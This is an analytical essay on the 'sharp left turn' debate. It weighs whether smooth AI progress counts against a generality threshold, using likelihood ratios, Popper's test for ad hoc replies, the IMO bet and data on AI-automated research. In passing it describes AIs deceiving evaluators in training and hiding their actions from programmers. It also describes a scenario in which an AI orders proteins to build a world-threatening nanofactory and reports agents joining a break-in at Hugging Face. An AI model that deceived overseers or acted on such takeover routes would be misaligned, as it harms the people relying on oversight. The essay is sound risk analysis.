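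*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which expressly does not represent Yudkowsky's or Soares's views, draws a sharper line. It treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and claims that a system without it has no truly transformative capabilities. An AI that transformed the economy while clearly lacking general intelligence would refute this view.

Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, though he described the threshold by its effect on society. Unlike the original AlphaFold, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods. He argued that neither system had much impact on the wider world, because people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time on bureaucracy. He thought this would continue until an AI could get around the bureaucracy.

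He also granted that a slightly weaker AI would come before any dangerous one. He expected an AI that could hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its programmers to come before one that could hide its actions completely, though perhaps only two hours before. He accepted that the underlying ability would grow continuously but disputed how much time this would give people. The time an AI spends at a given level can be observed only after it has left that level.

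### The markers of 2022 and 2023

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky defines the dangerous level as one at which an unaligned system kills everyone, so developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. In his example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, then persuades someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a tiny factory. This is much the same feat as building the nanomachinery he had discussed with Ngo.

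Soares's marker has parts that people can examine separately. The AI must master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its greatest feats, and it must be able to threaten the whole world more or less alone.

AI has made real but disputed progress in biology. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold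 for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The evidence on psychology is stronger, at least for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is a valuable skill, but expert performance at it does not amount to mastery of psychology.

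No known system meets the last condition. In August 2026, a brief independent investigation by METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack shows that AI agents can do serious damage together. But it was limited to one company, which then disclosed it, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found they were responsible.

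Soares anticipated the complaint that nobody could falsify his prediction. In a note in his post, he says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model. He could also imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he described them only as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" thresholds. Full superintelligence without a turn would obviously convince him, but too late to be useful. Because he thought most of the warning evidence had already arrived, he expected that skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late, which he acknowledged was awkward.

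While discussing limits on AI development in a 2023 interview with Patel, Yudkowsky said that starting at a GPT-5 level might leave much less room before "dangerous territory". GPT-5 did not exist yet, and he said he didn't know how capable it would be. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several stronger models. If he meant anything like the real GPT-5, he placed the danger somewhere beyond it, but he did not say how far.

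### What proponents said in 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *The Problem* (2025) that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. MIRI's researchers cite Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any human after three days.

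Like AlphaZero's success, this is weak evidence about open-ended work, where feedback is less reliable. MIRI expects weak AI systems to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, which describes the systems of late 2026 fairly well. Its researchers would have been uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. This wide range honestly reflects their uncertainty, but it also means that two years without such AI are very little evidence against their forecast.

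Proponents also point out that a system can cross a dangerous threshold while still being bad at the new skill. The first AIs to notice that they are in training and plan to deceive their evaluators do so clumsily, and observers may wrongly conclude that such behavior is harmless. A gradual rise in skill at deception would therefore be compatible with the proponents' view. They say many alignment problems relevant to superintelligence do not appear at lower levels of capability.

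Yudkowsky and Soares are more openly uncertain about where the threshold lies in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that we are "flying blind", because nobody knows exactly what happened in humans. They suggest it might have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worth having, something strange that nobody is considering, or a combination of abilities that worked only once each was good enough. For AI, they think there could be a dozen missing pieces, any one of which might let a system advance well beyond the others.

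They say their main conclusion doesn't depend on thresholds, only on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. In their view, thresholds matter mainly because they make it urgent to act early. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids were halfway to the moon.

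*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects objections from several critics who still found a threshold in the book. Boaz Barak thought the book implicitly assumes a sharp line between superintelligent AI and everything before it. Scott Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes frightening too fast for anyone to notice. He had argued with them about this and did not understand why they believed it. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander contrasts MIRI, which does not expect a warning clear enough to make waiting safe, with the many safety researchers who expect to understand the threat better once AI nears the dangerous level.

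### Whether the marker moved

The outcome proponents fear has stayed much the same. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario ended in nanotechnology, and so did his 2022 example of how an AI could kill everyone. The feat he told Ngo would not come before the end also involved nanotechnology. Soares describes a similar level of capability more broadly, as mastery of several sciences that would threaten the world.

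The predicted route to that outcome did change. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the jump to come from an AI redesigning itself over weeks or hours. By 2021 he thought that scale could produce fast gains without self-improvement, and that AI might stay below superintelligence for a while. The predicted start of rapid progress also changed. His drawing implied that AI would advance quickly from village idiot to Einstein, while MIRI's 2025 text places rapid change after human-level generality, which current systems may not have.

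The claims also became less specific. In 2021 Yudkowsky implied that he could name capabilities GPT-like systems lacked but would not do so publicly. By 2025 he and Soares were suggesting several missing pieces and saying that nobody knew how close the threshold was. These positions are compatible, since someone might know some of the missing pieces without knowing how many others are needed.

Proponents did not simply replace each marker after AI reached it. Yudkowsky allowed in advance that AI might pass restricted Turing tests and prove the Riemann hypothesis before reaching the threshold, and no known system has reached the outcomes he and Soares described. But proponents were clearly wrong about how quickly AI would pass through the human range, as Yudkowsky has conceded.

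### Memory and continual learning

Memory is among the easiest to test of the missing pieces in the 2025 supplement. If poor memory were holding AI back, improving it should produce unusually large gains. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context-management features, which suggests something like this. Difficulty handling earlier information can evidently hide much of what a model can do.

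However, the improvement was confined to a set of puzzles and concerned what the model could use during a task. Continual learning also requires a system to keep what it learns after the task is over. Testers could measure this by giving a model a long series of related jobs in an unfamiliar field and checking whether it does better on the later ones. Scores on separate tasks that each start afresh would show almost none of this.

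A commenter under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* imagined that language models might be 99 percent of the way to superintelligence. Developers would only need to run them in a constant loop, give them long-term memory and a good prompt for using it, and restart them if they went wrong. A model could then begin to pursue goals overnight without a sudden gain in intelligence. The reply was that the argument for near-certain doom requires this scenario to be highly probable, not just possible, and that AI systems still depend on people to maintain their data centers.

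Developers have already built weak versions of some of these parts. Agents work in loops for hours and keep notes. So far this has led to rapid improvement on long tasks, but no system has suddenly far surpassed the rest. That is modest evidence against the idea that any crude form of memory is enough to cause such a jump. It is weaker evidence about a system that could learn on the job as well as a person, because nobody has shown one.

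### AI that does AI research

AI that builds better AI is the oldest proposed threshold. It was the mechanism in the 2008 scenario. In 2022 Soares considered it unnecessary for a sharp left turn, and in the 2025 supplement he and Yudkowsky call it "decently likely". It also has the most data, although most of that data comes from the companies that build the models.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, under human supervision. OpenAI had its own figures, and METR later calculated a rate of progress from Anthropic's internal results.

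| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80 percent in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent in February 2026 | 26 percent in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed | 23 percent in March 2026 | 46 percent in October 2026 | OpenAI |
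| Speed at which Anthropic's internal capabilities index rose | Pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times that pace since | METR, from Anthropic's results |

The share of code that Claude writes is the easiest figure to misread. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If something similar holds inside AI companies, that share is a poor measure of how much faster Anthropic's research goes.

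The index of how much work Claude leads is more relevant to the question, and its rise within six months is striking. But Anthropic chose the categories and had its own models do the rating, so outsiders can't tell how a skeptical human judge would have scored the same work. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't make progress a quarter faster. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. On these assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the speed.

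Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. METR later estimated an acceleration close to twofold, with a confidence interval that includes values above and below two. That estimate measures how fast the models improved, and extra computing power or better ideas from people could explain part of the acceleration. So Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but the figures don't establish that Claude's contribution has doubled it.

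OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* it defines this as a system that works under human direction to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

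In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam read OpenAI's record on real research tasks as essentially flat. The October figures, which came later, count against that reading, at least for tasks of two to four hours. It is harder to dismiss his broader doubt that better results on tasks OpenAI selects and scores mean the company makes discoveries faster.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an independent test that found a clear gap between engineering and research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are too few for an estimate, but they fit the pattern in METR's tests, where models did worst at work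 that requires judgment.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that whatever prevents AI from fully automating AI research will also hold it back in other sectors, to varying degrees. If he is right, people can't count on an economic boom as a warning that AI is about to take over its own development.

A simple model shows how a gradual rise in automation could still cross a threshold. Let S stand for how good AI is at research and f for the share of research it does, and keep the human staff and the computing power fixed. Then the growth rate of S is

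g = c × S^(fλ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. Growth slows while fλ is below β and speeds up once fλ is above it. If λ were 0.8 and β were 0.6, the threshold would be f = 75 percent. Each doubling of S would then slow further growth by about 13 percent with half the research automated, or speed it up by about 9 percent with 90 percent automated.

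The numbers are invented, but they show why a smooth rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent cannot rule out an abrupt change at some higher share. To predict such a change, forecasters would have to measure f, λ and β. Anthropic's index is not a measure of f, because leading a project under supervision is different from doing a fixed share of all research, and nobody has good values for λ or β. Experiments also use a lot of computing power, which adding AI researchers does not supply. If computing power limits progress, even complete automation might not make growth speed up.

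People on both sides take the possibility seriously. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the critics in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks sudden large leaps now look unlikely, but says AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. He considers that much slower than the days or seconds Yudkowsky once entertained, and he expects people to use the AI systems of that time to help align the next ones.

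## How far smooth progress should shift belief, and when the threshold reply is ad hoc

Proponents of a sharp left turn can reply to evidence of smooth progress by saying that AI has not yet reached the generality threshold. They may be right, but anyone can protect a prediction from unwelcome evidence by saying that it concerns something further off. The strength of their reply depends on how likely a jump would have been by now if such a threshold exists, and on their reason for placing the threshold later.

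### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem uses it to turn old odds into new ones:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of infection, or odds of 1 to 1, and a test comes back negative. If 20 percent of infected people and 80 percent of uninfected people test negative, a negative result is one quarter as likely with an infection as without one. The odds of infection therefore fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. If both groups tested negative equally often, the result would not change the odds.

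Smooth progress is therefore evidence against a threshold only to the extent that it would be less likely with a threshold than without one. Critics who point out that the gradual view predicted smooth progress have given only one of these two probabilities. Proponents who reply that their own view predicted it too are claiming that the two probabilities are equal.

They can't claim that and also treat jumps as support. If a jump would make someone more confident that there is a threshold, the absence of a jump has to make them less confident, as Yudkowsky himself has explained in his essays on reasoning. MIRI cites the abrupt rise of Go programs as a reason to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. If Go counts in favor of that view, the years language models have spent in the human range count at least slightly against it.

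### A threshold somewhere in ten steps

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a threshold lies somewhere in the next ten equal steps of AI progress, and that it is equally likely to be at any of them. Suppose also that crossing a threshold would cause a visible jump and that nothing else would.

Five steps then go by without a jump. The chance of that was one half if there is a threshold and 100 percent if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is one half. The odds of a threshold fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which lowers belief in it from 50 to 33 percent.

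However, the chance of meeting it at the next step rises from 5 percent at the start (50 percent divided by ten steps) to 6.7 percent now (33 percent divided by the five remaining steps). Similarly, when someone searches a desk with ten drawers for keys that may not be there, each empty drawer makes it less likely that the keys are in the desk but more likely that they are in the next drawer.

Now suppose the person had a reason to expect the threshold late, and put only 5 percent of its probability in the first five steps and 95 percent in the last five. Five smooth steps would then be 95 percent likely even if the threshold exists, so seeing them lowers belief in it only from 50 to about 49 percent.

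| Steps without a jump | Belief in an evenly spread threshold | Chance of meeting it next | Belief in a late threshold | Chance of meeting it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 44% | 5.6% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% | 49% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8.3% | 28% | 13.8% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% | 16% | 16% |

Both cases follow from one formula, in which p is the original belief and F is the share of the threshold's probability that lay in the steps already taken:

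new belief = p (1 − F) / (1 − pF)

Most of the dispute over the threshold reply is about how much prior probability to put on the threshold lying in the range AI has already crossed. Critics think a good part of it belongs there, and proponents think very little does.

Placing the threshold late protects the belief for a while, but in the table, belief in the late threshold has dropped to 28 percent after eight smooth steps. The only way to avoid that drop is to move the threshold later again. The person also needs a reason for placing it late that doesn't come from the smooth record. Someone who started with an even spread, saw five smooth steps, and then decided that the threshold must have been late all along would be cancelling the evidence.

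The rising chance of meeting the threshold at the next step depends on there being a last step. Suppose instead that the steps continue without limit and that a threshold, if there is one, has a 10 percent chance of appearing at each step. Five smooth steps then lower belief in a threshold from 50 to 37 percent, and the chance of meeting it at the next step falls from 5 to 3.7 percent. So a smooth record is not, in general, a reason to think that danger is getting closer.

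The example also assumes that people would notice a jump when AI crosses the threshold. If they would miss one crossing in five, belief falls to 37.5 percent instead of 33, and about 6 of those 37.5 points are the chance that AI has already crossed unobserved. A jump could go unnoticed because pooled measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are poor at detecting a leap in a single specialty.

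It is also unclear what counts as a step. If each doubling of METR's time horizon is a step, there were more than ten between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which gave many opportunities to observe a threshold. If a step is a new method as important as training models to reason in writing, there have been one or two. Proponents who expect the threshold to require a new kind of system can reasonably say that few relevant steps have occurred, but they need to specify which kind of step they mean before the next one happens.

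### Past technologies as a starting point

The illustration started from 50 percent to keep the arithmetic easy. A real estimate could start from how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts does this and calls the rate for technology in general "extremely low". At the time, its researchers had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and had not finished looking. In their fuller survey, 12 of 38 trends had a large jump, which doesn't fit well with "extremely low", even allowing for how they picked the trends.

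The share of trends with a jump is also different from the chance of a jump in a particular decade. If the average trend in the survey had covered a century, 12 out of 38 would correspond to roughly 4 percent per decade. Someone who started at 4 percent and then saw five smooth steps, with a combined likelihood ratio of one half, would end up at about 2 percent. Someone who started at 95 percent would end up at about 90 percent. The smooth record halves the odds for both, but they still disagree almost completely because their starting points were so far apart.

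Proponents can answer that AGI is unlike other technologies. AI Impacts reviewed arguments for this, found none convincing, and listed what would strengthen several of them. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so finding it would bring a huge gain all at once. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a core of general intelligence. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. It would be persuaded by strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, together with evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

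Another argument is that if brain size is the main relevant difference between humans and other hominids, extra hardware could bring AI outsized gains. But if adding hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of capability. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly. Developers have in fact spent heavily on computing power for years, which strengthens this reply.

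The idea that AI lacks a few essential pieces resembles what AI Impacts calls uneven skills. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before people let it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore improve abruptly when such cars become common. AI Impacts points out that the same should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, but such replacements are common and large jumps are rare. People can also usually combine a new technology with existing ones instead of replacing everything at once.

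Easy copying could make an existing jump bigger but is unlikely to cause one. A developer with one AGI could soon run a huge number of them, but the same is true of any software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because it replaces players that were slightly worse.

Christiano prefers a narrower comparison. He argues that progress is mostly gradual in fields where people spend a lot of money and the results matter, because many people are already making the easy improvements. In an online discussion, a critic asked him where a field begins and ends. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers took it up, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was more crowded. If a small group built a transformative AI tomorrow using some new technique, a believer in gradual progress could say afterwards that the technique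 had been an uncrowded field.

That would be exactly the kind of ad hoc rescue that critics accuse proponents of. Christiano left less room for such a rescue by saying he would be surprised if a little-known technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He expects people to notice a promising technology and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one.

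### What makes a reply ad hoc

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. When an observation conflicts with a theory, its defenders can always add an assumption that removes the conflict. Popper accepted such additions only if they made the theory easier to test. An addition that only removes the conflict is ad hoc.

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, judged a series of theories over time rather than a single theory. He argued that scientists keep a core of beliefs and adjust the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. He called a research program progressive if these adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain facts that other people have already found.

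The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known one was not where Newton's theory predicted, and he was right once. In the 1840s he calculated where a planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its predicted path, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the discrepancy. Neither proposal was ad hoc in Popper's sense, since astronomers could test each by looking where the planet was supposed to be. But if Le Verrier's followers had answered each failed search by claiming that Vulcan was smaller and darker than they had thought, the proposal would have become ad hoc.

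For the threshold reply, this suggests four questions:

1. Did proponents state it before the smooth record came in?
2. Do they have a reason for placing the threshold late that doesn't depend on that record?
3. Does the reply rule out anything that people could observe in time to act on it?
4. Has the threshold stayed in the same place?

A reply can fail one or two of these questions and still be true, because they test only whether there is any good reason not to count the evidence against it.

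### What Soares said in advance

Soares addressed this complaint in the notes to his 2022 post, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that he would not count it against his view if a language model could learn to answer moral questions as well as it answers any others. He wrote this partly so that he could refer people back to it when they later asked him to change his mind.

His reason was that we should expect such a result whether alignment is easy or hard. Chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, he wrote, but nobody should conclude that a much smarter chimpanzee would be more willing than a much smarter squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood evolution. This amounts to claiming in advance, with an argument, that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it passes the first test, at least for evidence of this kind.

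But good answers to moral questions are evidence about alignment, whereas a smooth benchmark curve is evidence about capabilities. Soares did not put smooth curves on his list. The closest he came was saying that AI passing certain capability thresholds without a turn might change his mind, and he didn't specify which ones. So he neither excluded the smooth record beforehand nor promised to count it.

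Soares also expected most of the advance warning to be evidence people had already seen. If he is right, very little that happens before the turn should greatly change how likely people think it is, in either direction. His view is consistent, but it means that confidence in the turn has to rest almost entirely on arguments available in 2022, such as the comparison with human evolution. Someone who found those arguments weak at the time has no reason to find them stronger now.

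A commenter proposed a more specific test, asking whether Soares would change his mind if researchers found smooth scaling laws for a good measure of in-context learning. This would be better evidence than a smooth loss curve, because in-context learning needs no further training and the sharp left turn involves a system mastering fields it was not trained for. If in-context learning improved predictably from one model to the next, there would be one fewer possible source of a sudden leap.

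The proposed law would still not be decisive. Another reader of the post later pointed out that a language model can save knowledge, strategies and code in a database, so it can learn in ways that a test of its immediate input would miss. The law would be a fair test only if both sides first agreed that the leap should show up in that measure.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a much broader complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and they note at the start that their critics say this will destroy the world. They ask for a theory whose predictions can be tested on the systems that come before superintelligence, and they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory of how AI training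 works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models or to predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly. Yet whenever new evidence seemed to go against the theory, they say, the two argued that it had been compatible with the theory all along. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to be disproved, but think that either way the theory explains events only after they happen.

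This charge is serious and fits some of the record. Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot and Einstein gave no dates, and its defenders now say that nothing has tested it. But Barnett and colleagues weaken the charge by also arguing that the evidence goes against the theory. They say that if the theory were right, people should often catch present AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. They also argue that six kinds of AI misbehavior that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in support of the theory are all evidence against it. If present systems can count against the theory, then it does make predictions about them. The fairer complaint is that these predictions are weak and that the theory's defenders haven't said how much a failed one should lower confidence in it.

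MIRI had faced the same charge in earlier online debates. One critic compared its forecast to a prophecy that an asteroid will strike the Earth. Before moving everyone underground, people would want the prophet to tell them where in the sky to look for it. The critic argued that a theory of intelligence precise enough to justify 99 percent confidence in doom should also make unusual and precise predictions about what happens earlier.

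Someone defending MIRI replied that a prediction can only test one view against another. The defender said MIRI had made plenty of risky predictions compared with people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, and many were coming true. It had made very few compared with people who expected powerful AI agents but thought they would turn out harmless, because both groups expected much the same events until near the end. Those people had made equally few risky predictions against MIRI. The defender complained that many people had first denied that AGI was coming, then accepted it, and then dismissed the rest of MIRI's forecast as unfalsifiable.

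The reply is right that rival views often make the same near-term predictions, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence favors neither. But the reply doesn't fully answer the charge about thresholds, because one view is easier to refute than the other. One large, general jump in AI abilities would refute the claim that there is no threshold ahead, while the claim that there is one somewhere ahead is compatible with any finite stretch of smooth progress. Popper pointed out more generally that a claim that something exists somewhere is much harder to refute than a claim that it exists nowhere.

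Proponents can make the threshold reply testable by saying how far AI could progress without a jump before they would think they were wrong, even if they don't know exactly where the threshold is. For example, they could claim that it lies within the next ten steps. Each smooth step would make that claim less likely, and ten would refute it, whereas no amount of smooth progress can refute the claim that there is a threshold somewhere.

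### The mathematics olympiad bet

Yudkowsky once committed to a number in a bet with Christiano, a leading defender of gradual progress. The bet grew out of an exchange between them in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six very hard problems.

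The question was whether an AI built before the competition could win a gold medal, under the students' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. Christiano put less than 4 percent on an AI solving the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

Christiano expressed the stakes as a likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky's probability of an AI winning gold was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. He later softened this, saying that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question and that observers could reasonably choose not to update much.

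He also said beforehand how a gold medal would change his own forecasts:

| Forecast | Before | After a gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% |

In a discussion from about the same time, he put 30 percent on the world economy doubling within one year before it had ever doubled within four years. He gave only 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme future that Yudkowsky imagined. A gold medal would make him more inclined to think that takeoff depends on engineering effort and how people choose to work, and less on slow, smooth scaling. He would shift in the same direction, but less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

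In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the IMO's own graders marked Google's answers, while three former medalists marked OpenAI's at the company's request. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had already confirmed that he would judge the bet by whether an AI built before the 2025 competition could win gold. The market closed in December, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that it had resolved in favor of a gold medal, with Christiano's confirmation.

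So Yudkowsky won, but his win is little evidence of a threshold. Google's AI had already scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, though it took longer than the students are allowed. The rise to 35 points a year later was fast, but it started from silver level. Progress can be smooth and still much faster than people expect. The forecasters who were most surprised had expected gold to come later. Their median date was 2043 in July 2021 and 2026 by July 2024. After the result, one mathematician observed that METR's trend had put AI on course to solve problems that take people about an hour and a half at around this time.

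The set of problems also helped the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. An earlier version of Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30, and Google's specialized AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 the year before. Since 2000, only one other olympiad had included at least five problems as easy as these. Epoch AI concludes that the medals mostly showed that the models had become more reliable, since they had just one attempt at each proof and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

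Christiano had foreseen this weakness. He wrote that with four competitions to choose from, one would quite likely be easy, and that most of the chance of gold came from that possibility. He was testing an intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He had also warned that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in fields with heavy investment, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

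People who rejected Yudkowsky's theory could also expect a gold medal. A commenter who took his side of the bet for different reasons thought most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent. Christiano agreed that he was uneasy about being the one with the unusual opinion. If many believers in gradual progress also expected gold, the result is evidence against Christiano's judgment about mathematics but only weak evidence for a sharp left turn.

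The search for a bet was almost as informative as the result. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky suggested several outcomes that seemed to him to fit Christiano's picture of the future better than his own, including $10 trillion spent on training one model and the world economy doubling in four years before any catastrophe. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion training run either. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky would have found it hard to win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

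This supports the defense that rival views make the same near-term predictions. It also shows that a believer in gradual progress could name an observable result and attach a number to it. Soares did not do that for the sharp left turn in his notes.

### Judging each version of the reply

Proponents have given the threshold reply in several forms, and the four tests treat them quite differently.

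| Where the threshold is supposed to lie | Stated in advance? | Independent reason? | Rules anything out in time? | Stayed put? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of a quick climb from village idiot to Einstein, which language models have not begun | No | Some | No | No |
| At mastery of several sciences, enough to threaten the world | Yes | Weak | Hardly | Yes |
| At a missing piece, such as long-term memory | Yes, for pieces AI still lacks | Some | Yes, if the list is fixed | Too early to tell |
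| Somewhere unknown | Only in part | No | No | It has no fixed place |
| At the automation of AI research | Yes | Some | Yes | Mostly |

The defense of Yudkowsky's drawing is the clearest ad hoc case. His defenders say that a truly general system would still improve quickly, but they said so only after language models had improved slowly. Until somebody can recognize true generality, their reply keeps slow progress from counting against the drawing. They could make the reply testable by predicting, for example, that a model trained mostly on its own experience will go from ordinary to expert performance in open-ended work within a few months.

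Soares's version is more defensible, and it isn't ad hoc. No known system has reached the dangerous level he described in 2022, so nobody has had to move it. The version's main weakness is that the reason for expecting a sudden change at that level comes largely from one evolutionary case, which has a good rival explanation. It also rules out very little that anyone could observe early enough. A proponent who relies on this version should be as uncertain as that single case warrants.

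The idea of missing pieces could pass all four tests. People can point to abilities that humans have and current AI systems lack, and testers can check what happens when developers supply them. But when there are many candidate pieces, each test shifts belief only slightly. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent and thinks a dozen pieces are equally likely to be the one that causes a jump. If developers supply one of the twelve and no jump follows, belief falls only to about 48 percent. Such a small drop is fair if the list really has twelve entries and proponents cross off each one that fails. If they add a new piece whenever an old one disappoints, they are moving the threshold, and this version becomes ad hoc too.

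"Nobody knows where the threshold is" may be the most honest version of the reply, but it does the least to protect belief in a sharp left turn from the evidence of smooth progress. It implies that nobody knew beforehand that the threshold lay beyond the levels AI has now passed. Some of the probability must therefore have been on those levels, so F is greater than zero and smooth progress must lower belief. In the illustration, belief falls to 33 percent under complete ignorance about the ten steps. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that they don't know where the threshold is, but to say that the smooth record should barely change their belief, they need some knowledge of where it isn't.

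The threshold reply is strongest when it places the threshold at automated AI research. Yudkowsky described such a feedback loop in 2008, before the present record of smooth progress existed, although Soares later treated it as only one possible route to a sharp left turn. There is also a reason to expect a late threshold that doesn't depend on smooth benchmark scores, which is that AI can't take over the research that improves it until it is good at research. While people still do most of that research, both sides should expect fairly smooth progress, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

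That protection ends as more research is automated. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else, and showing that this one will would require a quantitative model or some other strong reason. If AI came to do nearly all of the work in a leading laboratory and progress did not accelerate for several years, proponents of this version would have to give it up. It would be much stronger if they stated now what share of the work and how many years they have in mind.

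## Whether gradual capability growth means alignment keeps pace

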